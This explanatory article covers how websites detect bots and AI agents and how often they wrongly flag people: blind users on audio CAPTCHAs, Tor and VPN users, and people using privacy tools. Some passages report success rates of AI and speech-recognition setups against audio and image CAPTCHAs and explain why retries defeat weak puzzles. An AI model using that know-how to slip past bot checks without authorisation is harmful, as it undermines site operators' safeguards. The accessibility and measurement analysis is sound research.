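# People wrongly flagged as bots or AI agents

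## How the checks work and how their mistakes are counted

Bot detection distinguishes people from bots, which are programs that send requests to websites or apps without a person operating them. Search engines use bots to read the web, and thieves use them to try out stolen passwords. To keep unwanted bots out, sites set puzzles, score the visitor's browser and connection, measure how the pointer moves, or ask for a face scan. Most people pass without much trouble, but others fail, for instance because their device, browser or body differs from what the check's designers expected. A person whom a check treats as a bot or AI agent is a false positive, and a bot or AI agent that a check accepts as a person is a missed agent.

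### Why sites check their visitors

*Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), an essay by Cloudflare, which filters traffic for other websites, begins with server capacity. A server that can handle 100 requests a second but receives 200 has to drop some, and dropping them at random turns away wanted visitors too. Site operators also want to stop attacks, bulk copying of their pages, fake accounts and advertising fraud. But web requests normally arrive without proof of who sent them. The server receives an internet address and some technical details of the browser, and the operator has to infer the rest from information that Cloudflare calls "inherently imprecise", since the visitor's machine is outside the site's control.

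AI browsing agents, which use a language model to operate websites for a user, make that inference harder. A simple script often fetches pages without running a real browser, so it is fairly easy to spot. An agent can open an ordinary browser and click through the same pages its user would. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) examined the routes by which people, older bots and agents reach websites and found that agents can use nearly all of them. In their recordings, ordinary Chrome had the same network fingerprint as several of the automated set-ups.

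People and bots can also have the same purpose. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between someone who asks an AI assistant to book concert tickets and someone who books them by hand, though a ticket seller might. Many people also differ from the typical visitor, who uses a mouse and a home connection. Cloudflare's examples include a visually impaired person using a screen reader, which turns a page into speech or braille, and employees whose company sends all their traffic through a shared intermediary server.

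The measured share of automated traffic depends on which requests are counted. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) cites Cloudflare's 2026 figure that more than 50% of internet traffic is now non-human. Cloudflare's public chart showed 57.4% in the week to 5 June, according to *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026), but that chart covers only requests for web pages. Browsers also request the images, scripts and fonts on each page, which many bots skip. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) queried the same Cloudflare database and found that bots made 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026.

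*Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), from the security company Imperva, attributes 53% of traffic in 2025 to bots, up from 51% the year before. Imperva's parent company, Thales (2026), splits the 53% into 40% harmful bots and 13% harmless ones, such as search crawlers. Imperva measures traffic to the applications it defends, where bots concentrate, so its figure and Cloudflare's lower one can both be right.

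All of these percentages come from detectors, so each person a detector wrongly flags slightly raises the bot share. TechnologyChecker noticed that the worldwide bot share jumped by about two points on 24 September 2026 and then stayed up. The share also jumped that day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Bots in unrelated countries are unlikely to have changed their behavior overnight, so Cloudflare probably began to classify some traffic differently, though it had posted no explanation by 1 October.

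### What the checks look at

Puzzles are the oldest kind of evidence. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for programs. The search engine AltaVista put distorted text in front of one of its forms in 1997, three years before researchers at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name. Rijo explains that the idea was economic, since a person spends a few seconds of attention once, while a spammer has to do so thousands of times. Some newer puzzles give the work to the computer instead. Anubis, a tool from 2025, makes the visitor's browser work through a calculation before the page loads, which takes little computing for one visitor and a good deal for a mass scraper. The calculation presumably takes longer on an old phone than on a new one.

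Checks of network and browser properties require nothing of the visitor. The site looks up the reputation of the internet address and reads the browser's type, fonts, screen size and similar details. Together these details form a browser fingerprint, by which the browser can be recognised. Counting requests per address is unreliable when many people share one address. In an example from Cloudflare, a site lets each address make 10 requests a second. If the site recognises that an address belongs to a VPN, a service that relays many customers' traffic through shared servers, it may raise the limit there to 100. If it doesn't, a few dozen people reading the news at once look like one machine sending many requests.

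Behavioural biometrics measure how someone types, scrolls and moves a pointer. Cloudflare's Precursor, introduced in July 2026, collects mouse movements and keyboard timing over a whole visit, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Precursor Detects Bots and AI Agents Through Continuous Behavioral Analysis* (2026). It can revise the visitor's score during the visit and re-examine a check the visitor has already passed, according to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). In principle, someone could pass the first check and still fail later while filling in a form.

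Device attestation checks the device instead of the person. The device or its maker supplies a cryptographic statement about the hardware and software in use. Apple built one version into its phones and computers in 2022, and Cloudflare's *Private Access Tokens* presents it as a way to let their owners skip CAPTCHAs. In a later essay, Cloudflare warned that giving tokens only to devices with attestation would exclude people with older devices.

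Other checks examine the body. A liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a photo, a replay or a synthetic video. Iris or fingerprint scans can also establish that nobody enrols twice. This is one form of proof of personhood, a way for people to show that they are real and, often, that they have enrolled only once. People who lack the required body part, or cannot hold it still in front of the sensor, can fail these checks even when they are honest.

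Platforms that handle text may check whether it reads as though a language model wrote it. A survey company can check answers this way, and a social network can check a profile or a series of posts. These checks rely on writing style, which varies a great deal from person to person.

Finally, a third party that already knows the visitor can vouch for them. Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced one such plan in June 2026. Sites with strong knowledge of a visitor's identity would issue anonymous cryptographic tokens, which another site could verify but not link to the person who received them. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* gives no date for deployment. Sites that rely on vouching inherit the issuers' errors, so a person whom every issuer has turned away would have no token to show the next site.

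Sites commonly combine several kinds of evidence into a bot score, which estimates how likely a visit is to be automated. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 uses a reversed scale, from 0.0 to 1.0, where values near 1.0 indicate a probable person. A script on the page gathers signals and obtains a short-lived token, the site's server sends the token to Google, and Google returns the score. Rijo writes that most sites set the threshold at 0.5. The visitor never sees the score. The free version is limited to a million assessments a month. After that, it returns 0.9 for everybody with no visible sign that it has stopped scoring, so the score no longer flags anyone, human or bot.

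### Thresholds and error rates

The line at 0.5 is a threshold, the score at which a site changes how it treats a visitor. Xu and Li define a threshold rule for their own score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is used to admit AI agents to services built for them. The service allows an operation only if the score reaches the level required for that operation and the visitor satisfies the site's other access controls. Reading a page could require a lower score than making a payment. If the score is too low, the service may refuse the operation or ask for a further test. Besides high and low scores, their scheme has a third outcome for visits that yield too little evidence to score, and the service's policy determines how these are treated. Checks on people can also lack evidence. A person who blocks scripts for privacy may supply almost none, and someone has to decide whether to count that against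 them.

The false positive rate is the share of real people whom a check flags, either among everyone or within one group. The miss rate is the share of bots that the check doesn't flag. If a higher bot score means a visit is more likely automated, and *t* is the threshold for flagging it, the false positive rate is the probability that a human visit scores *t* or more, and the miss rate is the probability that a bot's visit scores less than *t*. Raising *t* never increases the false positive rate and never decreases the miss rate. As long as some people score higher than some bots, no threshold brings both rates to zero, so the operator has to choose how many errors of each kind to accept. Precursor has configurable modes for this purpose, which Cloudflare describes as balancing security against the effect on users. Better evidence can lower both rates at once.

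An invented example shows what an overall rate can hide. A site receives 1,000,000 visits, 500,000 of them from people. Of those human visits, 10,000 come from users of assistive technology, the hardware or software that disabled people use to operate a device. Examples include screen readers, dictation and switches (buttons or sensors used in place of a keyboard and mouse).

| Visits from | Number | Share flagged | Visits flagged |
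|---|---|---|---|
| Users of assistive technology | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Other people | 490,000 | 0.5% | 2,450 |
| Bots | 500,000 | 95% | 475,000 |

The check wrongly flags 3,450 of 500,000 human visits, an overall false positive rate of 0.69%. Of its 478,450 flags, 475,000 (99.3%) are correct. A company selling the check could truthfully advertise both percentages, but users of assistive technology make only 2% of the human visits and receive 1,000 of the 3,450 wrongful flags (29%). Their false positive rate is twenty times everyone else's.

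This is hard to see in the overall rate because it is an average weighted by group size. The 2% of users who use assistive technology are flagged 10% of the time, and the other 98% are flagged 0.5% of the time, which gives an overall rate of 0.69%. If the vendor fixed the problem completely, so that the check never flagged a user of assistive technology, the overall rate would drop only to 0.49%. Someone looking only at that rate could easily overlook both the harm and the improvement.

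Suppose the operator tightens the threshold so that the check catches 98% of bots, but the false positive rate rises to 1.5% for most people and 25% for users of assistive technology. Missed bots fall from 25,000 to 10,000, while wrongly flagged human visits rise from 3,450 to 9,850. Whether stopping 15,000 more bots justifies flagging 6,400 more human visits depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The operator makes that judgment, and is mostly affected by the missed bots.

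Another reason to doubt the 99.3% is that it depends on the mix of traffic as much as on the check. If the original check ran with the same error rates on a page where only 5% of the million visits were automated, it would flag 47,500 bots and 6,555 people, so about one flag in eight would be wrong. It therefore matters whether bots make up 35% of requests or 57%, and a vendor's figure from a heavily attacked login page may not apply to a library catalogue.

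The harm from a wrong flag also depends on what happens next. A puzzle that the person solves in five seconds does little harm, but for someone who cannot see the puzzle, the flag amounts to a refusal. Two products with the same false positive rate may therefore do very different amounts of harm, and their rates are hardly comparable unless both count the same thing.

### Many checks, one person

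People face these checks repeatedly. If each check wrongly refuses a person with probability *p*, and the refusals are independent, the person passes all *k* checks with probability (1 − *p*)^*k* and is refused at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Over ten checks, the chance of at least one refusal is about 5% if *p* is 0.5% and 65% if *p* is 10%.

The formula assumes that the checks fail independently, which is doubtful. A rate of 10% can arise because every user of assistive technology fails one check in ten, more or less by luck, or because one user in ten fails every time. For example, that one user in ten might work with a switch, which produces no pointer movement, and all ten checks might treat missing pointer movement as the mark of a bot. The chance that a given user of assistive technology is refused at least once would then be 10%, well below the 65% that the formula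 gives, but anyone refused once would be refused all ten times. Under independence, only one person in ten billion would be refused ten times in a row. The average is one refusal per person in both cases, but independent failures are a nuisance spread over most of the group, while failures concentrated in the same people shut one user in ten out of all ten sites.

Real cases presumably fall somewhere in between, but there is reason to expect them to be closer to the second. A handful of companies supply the checks. Weiss and colleagues report that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, and Elmore and Wolters report in *Introducing Precursor* that Cloudflare's Turnstile check runs nearly 3 billion times a day. TechnologyChecker found some bot defence on 5.7 million business domains and reCAPTCHA on 3.6 million of those. These counts don't measure how often the same person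 fails repeatedly, but they do mean that someone whom one detector misjudges is likely to run into it again on the next site. Even if the next site uses a different product, that product may look for the same traits.

The same reasoning applies to a second attempt on a single site. Trying again helps a person who failed by bad luck, but not one whose switch will again produce no pointer movement. A fallback, meaning another route for people who cannot pass the main check, helps them only if it uses different evidence.

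### Why operators rarely see these errors

A refused person usually leaves. The site's log records the visit as a blocked bot, and nothing in the entry distinguishes it from the hundreds of thousands of correct ones. By TechnologyChecker's reading of its own data, bot defence on the web mostly consists of a CAPTCHA on a contact form, so a person who wants to complain may have to pass another check first. If the operator later trains a new detector on its old logs, with past blocks as examples of bots, the detector may well learn to repeat the mistake.

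The Next Web reports that Ilya Grigorik, an engineer at the e-commerce company Shopify, said of the token plan that every extra challenge or false positive can turn a purchase into an abandoned cart. But people abandon carts for many reasons, and a shop cannot tell which carts were abandoned because of its bot filter.

Missed agents are far easier to notice than wrongly flagged people. They leave behind spam, fraudulent orders and hijacked accounts, and anyone can test for them in bulk. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome, a company that sells bot protection, tried 10 test bots on 21,491 websites. All ten got through on 65.3% of the sites, and 2.4% stopped them all. To test for wrongly flagged people, someone would have to recruit people with many kinds of disability, device and connection and have them visit the same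 sites by hand. That is slow and expensive, and a vendor has little to gain from the answer.

An operator could learn something by letting a random sample of flagged visits through and watching what the visitors do. In the invented example, a 1% sample would contain about 4,785 visits. About 35 would be human, including about ten by users of assistive technology, with no label to identify them. That might be enough for a rough overall rate, but it is useless for estimating the rate for those users, who have the most at stake. Measuring their rate requires recruiting a fair number of them directly. The four classifiers that Xu and Li trained recognised all 24 human test visits, which came from four people. Even if the visits were independent, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false positive rate of up to about 12%. Showing that a check flags fewer than 0.5% of visits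 by users of assistive technology would take roughly 600 such visits without an error.

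## CAPTCHA puzzles and blind users

Since 2009, several research teams have measured how often blind people fail audio CAPTCHAs, the usual substitute for visual ones. Participants typically failed standard audio puzzles more than half the time.

### How the puzzles work and whom they stop

A text CAPTCHA requires visitors to type distorted letters shown in a picture. A screen reader cannot read letters inside a picture. Websites normally attach a written description to an image so that screen readers can read that instead, but a description containing the letters would also give them to bots. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a note from the web standards body W3C, lists other people who struggle with distorted letters, including people with dyslexia, low vision or a learning disability, and people who seldom use the Latin alphabet.

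Image CAPTCHAs require the visitor to recognise objects, for example by clicking every square that contains a pedestrian crossing. Dyslexic visitors don't have to read distorted letters, but the change doesn't help blind visitors. Some visual puzzles also require a steady hand. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) describe sliders, where the visitor drags a puzzle piece into a gap while the site checks the timing and accuracy of the movement. Someone who uses a keyboard or switch may be unable to drag the piece, and someone with a tremor may keep missing the gap.

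Logic puzzles use plain text, so a screen reader can read them aloud. In September 2025, Luxembourg's government portal, MyGuichet, asked visitors "what is half of 10?", according to *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025), an article on the country's official accessibility site, accessibilite.public.lu. Most blind visitors can answer that at once. The question is unlikely to stop a language model, but it can stop a person with dyscalculia, a learning disability that affects arithmetic.

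An audio CAPTCHA plays letters, digits or words, usually distorted and mixed with noise, and the visitor types what they hear. Unlike a picture, the sound is gone once it has played. W3C reports that few audio CAPTCHAs let people pause or rewind, and that a listener who misses one digit often gets a new puzzle. Some sites let people download the clip, so they can replay it in their own audio player and take notes. But the web form may time out before they finish, which is hardest on people who listen, type or think slowly.

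Deafblind people can use neither picture nor audio CAPTCHAs. Many read with a braille display, which needs text, but most CAPTCHAs are designed to withhold it. *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from the web accessibility organisation WebAIM, reports that 115 of 1,780 respondents in July and August 2026 were blind and also deaf or hard of hearing.

### What the user studies found

Bigham and Cavender (2009) ran the first large test of audio CAPTCHAs, reported in *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*. They gave ten types of audio CAPTCHA from major sites, including Google, Facebook and PayPal, to 89 blind and 73 sighted people online. Blind participants solved 43% on the first try, averaging 50.9 seconds. Sighted participants solved 39% of the same audio puzzles, averaging 22.8 seconds, and nearly 80% of visual puzzles, averaging 9.9 seconds.

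Blind people were no worse than sighted people at understanding the audio clips. They did worse overall because they could only use the audio puzzles. On the first try, the false positive rate was 57% for blind participants using audio puzzles and about 20% for sighted participants using pictures.

Second and third tries rarely helped, and many puzzles remained unsolved. If each try had had an independent 43% chance of success, about 81% of the puzzles would have been solved within three tries. The failures were evidently concentrated in particular puzzles, particular people or both, a pattern that can block people rather than just delay them. None of the fifteen blind high school students in one introductory programming class could solve the audio CAPTCHA that their course required.

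Audio CAPTCHAs were difficult for blind users partly because of the controls. Users had to move from the play button to the answer box with a screen reader, and its speech played over the clip. Bigham and Cavender put the controls into the answer box, so that the full stop key played or paused the clip and the comma key went back one second. First-try success rose from 42.9% to 68.5%, and the average number of attempts fell from 2.21 to 1.56. The audio was unchanged, so the new controls made the puzzle no easier for a speech recogniser.

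In *Blind and Human* (2020), Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues recruited 67 visually impaired people, mostly from the United States and India, to compare a standard audio CAPTCHA with four new designs. One of the researchers is blind. The team also ran the clips through Google's off-the-shelf speech recognition and counted a clip as broken if the software transcribed everything in it.

| Puzzle | What the person does | Solved | Average time | Clips broken |
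|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Types the characters heard | 42.9% | 53.6 s | 0 of 3 |
| Pauses | Types characters spaced two seconds apart | 76.2% | 35.4 s | 6 of 9 |
| Math | Gives the total of a short sum | 89.2% | 31.7 s | 2 of 9 |
| Character | Counts how often one character occurs | 86.9% | 32.7 s | 1 of 9 |
| Categories | Counts, for example, the bird sounds | 70.3% | 31.1 s | None, using a sound classifier |

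The new designs may look slightly better here than they should because, according to the paper, the standard puzzle came first in each session and lacked the one-second lead-in that the others had. But these disadvantages are unlikely to explain a gap of 27 points or more, and the 42.9% agrees with the result from 2009. Participants also varied widely, solving between 46% and 100% of the puzzles in the study.

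Counting and adding puzzles require people to keep a running total in their heads, which not everyone can do. Their answers are also easier to guess. Fanelle and colleagues estimate that a random guess has about a 9% chance of solving a Character or Categories puzzle and a 1% chance of solving a Math puzzle, or 3% if the guesser always picks the most likely total. A bot that can retry a few dozen times could get past any of them.

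*Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Usable and Secure Audio reCAPTCHA* (Jain, Tripathi and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that replaces random digits with phrases from old radio programmes and podcasts that speech software has partly failed to transcribe. Participants solved roughly 80% of these puzzles. Listeners can use the meaning of a phrase to work out a word they can't hear over the noise, which they can't do with random digits. But language models can also use context, and speech software has improved a great deal since 2019.

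The largest recent study is much less informative about blind people. Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds then in use on popular websites, but they tested no audio CAPTCHAs. They recorded participants' age, education and input method, but not whether they had a disability. On average, participants took 3 to 5 seconds to click reCAPTCHA's checkbox, 9 to 15 to solve distorted text, 15 to 26 to solve reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, and 18 to 32 to solve those of hCaptcha, a rival service. They got about 81% of reCAPTCHA's image puzzles right, compared with 81% of hCaptcha's at the easy setting and 71% at the difficult one.

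Those results come from people who were willing to finish. In a follow-up, 174 of the 574 people who began the paid task dropped out, some of them presumably because they were tired of the puzzles. On hCaptcha's difficult setting, solving time rose by about 0.28 seconds per year of age, so a 60-year-old would need about 11 seconds more than a 20-year-old. A time limit based on younger testers would cut off more older users.

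Screen reader users' own reports agree with these tests. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*, which drew 1,539 responses in December 2023 and January 2024, CAPTCHA was the most problematic item on the web "by a notable margin", ahead of misbehaving menus and meaningless links. Respondents with disabilities were twice as likely as the others to rank it as a problem. WebAIM did not control who took part, and its list described CAPTCHAs as images of text, so the ranking is weak evidence about newer kinds. It is still the latest ranking, because the published results of the 2026 survey do not include one. About two-thirds of respondents to the 2023–24 survey rarely or never contacted a site's owner about a barrier.

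### Noise, listeners and speech recognition

Designers of audio CAPTCHAs add noise and distortion because software can easily transcribe clear speech, but this also makes the speech harder for people to understand. In Marketplace's *Why blind internet users are angry with Google, CAPTCHA* (2013), Bigham described the search for a "sweet spot" where people can follow the clip but programs cannot. The systems he had found easier for people were probably also the easiest for programs. Another man in the story played one clip about 30 times and never passed.

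Fanelle and colleagues' Pauses puzzle is a small example of the same trade-off. It differed from the standard puzzle mainly in its two-second gaps, which gave the screen reader time to read out each typed letter before the next one played. Users' accuracy rose from 42.9% to 76.2%, but the share of clips the software broke also rose, from none to two-thirds. The comparison included only three standard clips, so the software's improvement could be luck, but some improvement would be expected because separate characters are easier to transcribe.

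Whether there are still audio CAPTCHAs that people can solve and software can't depends on how good the software has become. In *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven audio CAPTCHAs on people and on AI, making 30 clips of each kind. Their 63 human participants included 36 visually impaired people, but the paper does not break down the results by group. They also tested three language models that accept audio, and two speech recognisers whose transcripts went to OpenAI's GPT-4o, using different prompts to make ten AI set-ups in total.

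| Puzzle | What the clip contains | Clips that every tester solved first time | Clips solved by AI, worst to best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geetest | Spoken numbers, no noise | 100% | 93–100% |
| Google | Distorted speech with noise | 23% | 70–97% |
| MTCaptcha | Spoken numbers over music | 80% | 10–47% |
| Telephone | Telephone-quality speech with noise | 23% | 3–30% |
| Math | A spoken sum | 80% | 0–63% |
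| Character | A digit to count | 50% | 17–97% |
| Arkose Labs | Sounds to classify | 77% | 3–47% |

Three people tried each clip, and the human column shows only the result of whoever needed the most attempts. Google's 23% therefore means that all three testers succeeded on the first try for 7 of the 30 clips. The average person's first-try success rate could be as high as 74%, if two of the three testers solved every remaining clip on the first try. Even then, the best AI set-up would be ahead, with 97%. The noise in this puzzle stops people more than it stops software, and removing it, as Geetest does, lets both through.

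Ding and colleagues conclude that existing audio CAPTCHAs are broadly vulnerable, which is fair for Google, Geetest and Character. On MTCaptcha and Arkose Labs, people did clearly better than the AI, but that gap gives little protection, because a bot that solves 47% of the clips needs about two attempts on average and can keep trying. A site can limit attempts, but that could also shut out a blind person who needs a third or fourth try, as the slowest tester did on 17% of the Arkose Labs clips. The gap has probably narrowed since the study, because GPT-4o and the small audio models it tested are well behind the AI of late 2026.

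The researchers' own proposal uses sine-wave speech, which replaces the voice with a few whistling tones. People can follow it once they have heard the original sentence. The visitor hears a clear recording and then picks out the whistled version of it. Every participant passed on the first attempt, and all ten AI set-ups failed every time. Without the clear recording, nobody solved the puzzle in fewer than three attempts. The puzzle also depends on random downsampling, which discards part of the signal. When the researchers turned this step off, a simple program that compared loudness solved every clip. They did not test a model trained on sine-wave speech, which is what an attacker would build if many sites used the puzzle.

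Image puzzles also do a poor job of telling people from programs. Searles and colleagues compared their human results with published attacks, in which programs solved 85% of reCAPTCHA's image puzzles and 98% of hCaptcha's. People in the study solved 81% of reCAPTCHA's and 71–81% of hCaptcha's. The attacks date from 2020 and 2021, and both the puzzles and the software have changed since.

Blind people benefit from that software too. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 60.1% of respondents commonly used AI to describe images, and accessibilite.public.lu reports that some blind people have language models solve their CAPTCHAs, with a high success rate. In those cases a program does solve the puzzle, but for a legitimate user, and a puzzle hard enough to stop the program would shut that user out again.

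### What the accessibility standards require

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), also from W3C, are the usual standard for judging whether disabled people can use a site. Criterion 1.1.1 requires a text alternative for anything that isn't text, such as a picture. It makes an exception for CAPTCHAs, because a full text alternative would contain the answer. The site must still identify the image as a CAPTCHA in text and offer another form of the puzzle that uses a different sense. The exception covers only the content of the puzzle, so the buttons around it must still work from a keyboard.

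WCAG 2.2 introduced criterion 3.3.8, which covers logging in. A site may not make any login step depend on a cognitive test, such as remembering a password or solving a puzzle, unless it also offers a login method without one or helps users complete the test, for example by letting a password manager fill in the field. The criterion also allows tests that ask users to recognise objects or to identify a picture or other non-text content they previously gave the site. A site may therefore ask users to pick out pedestrian crossings in a grid of images, but it may not require them to do a sum or read distorted letters without help or an alternative. The criterion has limited effect on contact forms, where many sites put their CAPTCHAs, because sending a message is not logging in.

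The two criteria require an alternative but set no minimum success rate for it. A login page with a picture grid and a noisy audio clip can satisfy both criteria, even though a deafblind person can use neither version and many blind people will fail the audio one.

W3C's own guidance is more demanding, but W3C has not kept it up to date. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA publication history* begins with a working draft from November 2003, followed by the first finished note in November 2005. After a gap of more than twelve years, W3C issued four drafts in 2018 and 2019 and two finished versions in August and December 2019. The December 2021 version is a draft again. According to W3C's *Research Questions Task Force Meeting Resolutions*, the group responsible decided in November 2021 to aim for a W3C Statement, which, unlike a draft note, has the endorsement of W3C as a whole.

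As of October 2026, the note's publication history showed nothing after the 2021 draft, which predates the tokens that Apple devices have supplied since 2022. In December 2025 Sajka (2025), one of the note's editors, wrote to colleagues that it was still an "active edit", although nobody had edited it recently. Nobody in the group could update the section on current techniques. Sajka hoped that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, might help early in 2026.

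The draft warns that version 2 of reCAPTCHA, which is still common and uses a checkbox and a picture grid, had begun to deny some visitors the audio option it displays on screen. Blind visitors who are denied the audio are left with only the pictures. Participants in W3C's *RQTF meeting* (2024) noted continuing problems with the conditions on the audio option.

### CAPTCHAs on Luxembourg's public websites

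In September 2025, Luxembourg's accessibility office checked 821 public websites for CAPTCHAs, using a tool that recognises 13 CAPTCHA products. It found one on 101 sites, or about one in eight. Ninety-eight used reCAPTCHA, two used Friendly Captcha, which makes the visitor's computer do a calculation, and one used hCaptcha. Of the reCAPTCHA sites, 53 had an interactive version 2 with object recognition. accessibilite.public.lu advises against that version because W3C found problems with its audio and keyboard navigation.

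Municipalities and their associations ran 37 of the 101 sites, other public institutions ran 58, and central government ran only 6. The office takes central government's low number as evidence that other solutions exist. The true total is probably higher, since staff also found inaccessible CAPTCHAs by hand that the tool had not recognised. One showed four pictures, and the visitor had to click on the headset. The survey counted products and did not measure how many residents gave up on a form.

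On the 45 reCAPTCHA sites without picture puzzles, blind users' access depends largely on how the site handles a doubtful score, since it may show a traditional puzzle or block the user outright. The article recommends testing with assistive technology before deployment and suggests that a contact form may need only a spam filter, which checks the message rather than the sender.

### Accounts that let people skip the puzzle

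hCaptcha offers a different kind of fallback, an accessibility account. A person registers an email address, follows a link that arrives by email and receives a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores. On later visits to sites that use hCaptcha, the cookie takes the place of a solved puzzle. This can help people whom no sensory puzzle suits, including deafblind people, and it removes the time limit and the dragging as well. Unlike a second clip or another grid, it uses different evidence from the main check.

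At the 2024 W3C meeting, Sajka raised the problem of CAPTCHA services that require people to disclose a disability to get past an inaccessible puzzle. The minutes don't name the services. Even without a medical certificate, an address on a list of accessibility accounts suggests that its owner is disabled. Sighted visitors disclose nothing comparable when they solve a picture puzzle.

The light registration also makes the accounts easy to abuse, because bots can register email addresses too. hCaptcha therefore limits how often a cookie works before the user has to renew it. A blind person who meets many puzzles in a day uses up a low quota, but raising it makes each fraudulent account more useful to bot operators. Asking for proof of disability would allow a higher quota, but that disclosure would be much more intrusive.

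None of the user studies above tested these accounts, so there is no success rate to compare with the 43% for audio. Visitors have to know that the accounts exist, and may find out only after a puzzle has blocked a purchase or an application. The cookie also has to stay in the browser, so people who block third-party cookies, browse in private windows or clear their data when they close the browser may have to start again each time.

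## Browser and network scores: users of Tor, VPNs and rare browsers

Many sites now avoid puzzles where they can and judge visitors by their browser and connection instead. Blind visitors benefit as much as anyone if they pass the check. People are most likely to fail if they hide their IP address or browsing history, share an IP address with many strangers, or use an uncommon browser.

### How an invisible check judges a visit

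The first piece of evidence is the visitor's internet address, which the server knows before it responds. Cloudflare rates each address by how much malicious traffic has come from it, as Khattak, Fifield and colleagues explain in *Do You See What I See?* (2016). An address with a bad enough record can trigger a challenge straight away.

The score may also depend on cookies and browsing history. According to Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, Google says reCAPTCHA v3 analyses mouse movements, typing patterns and browsing history. (Roundtable sells a competing detector.) A browser someone has used for months usually has cookies from many sites, while a newly started bot may have none.

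A script on the page then reads the browser fingerprint. It may look for contradictions, such as a browser that identifies itself as a phone's but reports a desktop screen. It can also run tests. Turnstile picks from a changing set of hidden tests and gives harder ones to visitors who seem automated, according to Cloudflare's 2022 launch statement. One common test makes the browser draw hidden text and examines the pixels. Fonts, graphics software and hardware affect the drawing, so it helps show whether the browser has identified itself correctly. It also helps a site recognise the same browser later, which is why some privacy tools block or add noise to these drawings.

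Finally, the check turns the evidence into a score or a pass-or-fail result. Cloudflare's bot score runs from 1 to 99, and scores below 30 indicate a probable bot, according to the technology comparison site AIMultiple. Site owners write their own rules for what happens at each score. Turnstile only reports success or failure and offers no puzzle as an alternative. A person who fails it can try again, switch browsers or leave.

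### Why privacy protection looks suspicious

Tor is a network that hides who is visiting a website. It passes each connection through three computers run by volunteers, and the website sees only the address of the last one, called the exit. A VPN also replaces the visitor's address with a shared one. In both cases, the visitor inherits the reputation of everyone else who uses that address, which Khattak and colleagues call "fate-sharing". They cite a Cloudflare support page where the company said that it did not single out Tor users, but that spammers and attackers on the network gave exit addresses a bad reputation.

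Other privacy tools remove evidence that would count in the visitor's favour. A private window starts without the usual cookies, and a browser that masks its fonts or blocks drawing tests is harder to tell from a bot that is hiding something. Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) says that the better people protect their privacy, the worse the treatment they get: registration walls, block pages and endless CAPTCHAs. It does not say how often this happens.

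As an invented example, suppose half of all visits are automated, and 90% of bots but only 10% of people arrive without cookies. A visit without cookies then has a 90% chance of coming from a bot. Suppose the same percentages apply to blocked drawing tests. A check that treats the two signs as independent would multiply the odds by nine twice, giving odds of 81 to 1, or a 98.8% chance that the visitor is a bot. But if one privacy setting causes both signs, so they always occur together, the second adds no information and the chance is still 90%. A trained model can learn that the signs go together, but only if its training data include enough privacy-minded people and don't label them as bots.

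*FP-Inconsistent* (2024) describes a detector that looks for contradictions in browser fingerprints. Its developers tested it on Safari, the privacy browser Brave, Tor Browser, and Chrome with each of two ad blockers. Only Tor Browser produced false positives. The developers accepted this because Tor probably has less than 1% of the browser market. At that share, the detector could wrongly flag every Tor visit and its overall false positive rate would rise by less than one percentage point.

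### How websites treated Tor users in 2015

The most detailed measurement of this problem, by Khattak and colleagues, is more than eleven years old. Over five days in August 2015, they requested the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through each of about 900 Tor exits, and once without Tor. They counted a site as discriminating against Tor if the direct request returned a normal page and the Tor request returned an error.

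On average, 3.67% of requests through a Tor exit returned an error page, compared with 0.32% of direct requests. Another 9.5% of Tor requests failed without a web response, compared with 0.9% of direct ones. Some of those failures were probably blocks as well, although an overloaded exit can also drop a connection.

Nearly a quarter of the sites refused at least some Tor visits, so the 3.67% understates how many sites turned Tor users away. No site refused every Tor exit, but about 16 refused more than 60% of them, 69 refused between 10% and 50%, and 150 refused fewer than 10%. Many sites also restricted what Tor users could do beyond the home page. Google's home page was open to every exit, but its search refused 23–40% of them, depending on the day. Wikipedia let Tor users read articles but not edit them.

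Some evidence suggests that sites blocked Tor exits because of other people's abuse. A site that blocks every address on a public list of Tor exits should refuse quiet new exits as often as busy old ones. If the site reacts to abuse, it should refuse busy old exits more often, because more abuse has passed through them. The retailer Best Buy followed the second pattern. The odds that it refused an exit were 2.4 times as high for each additional percentage point in the exit's chance of being picked by Tor. Two sites that used Cloudflare refused no exit less than about 30 days old. Across all sites together, however, neither age nor traffic had a significant effect, so abuse doesn't explain every block.

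Tor also sends more people through its fastest exits. If a site refused busy exits more often, the average over all exits understates how often it refused a typical user. A second data set avoids this problem because Tor chose the exits in its usual way. Volunteers around the world ran a program that downloaded pages twice within seconds, once through Tor and once directly. In 1.7 million such pairs, from September 2014 to July 2015, only the Tor request failed in 6.8% and only the direct request failed in 1.8%. If the 1.8% reflects how often requests fail by chance, Tor caused failures in about 5% of pairs.

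About half of the 6.8% were block pages, and Cloudflare served roughly 70% of those. Visitors could get past Cloudflare's page by solving a CAPTCHA, but they could not get past the one from Akamai, another company that delivers websites. In 2018, developers created the first anonymous Privacy Pass tokens to spare Tor users some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs.

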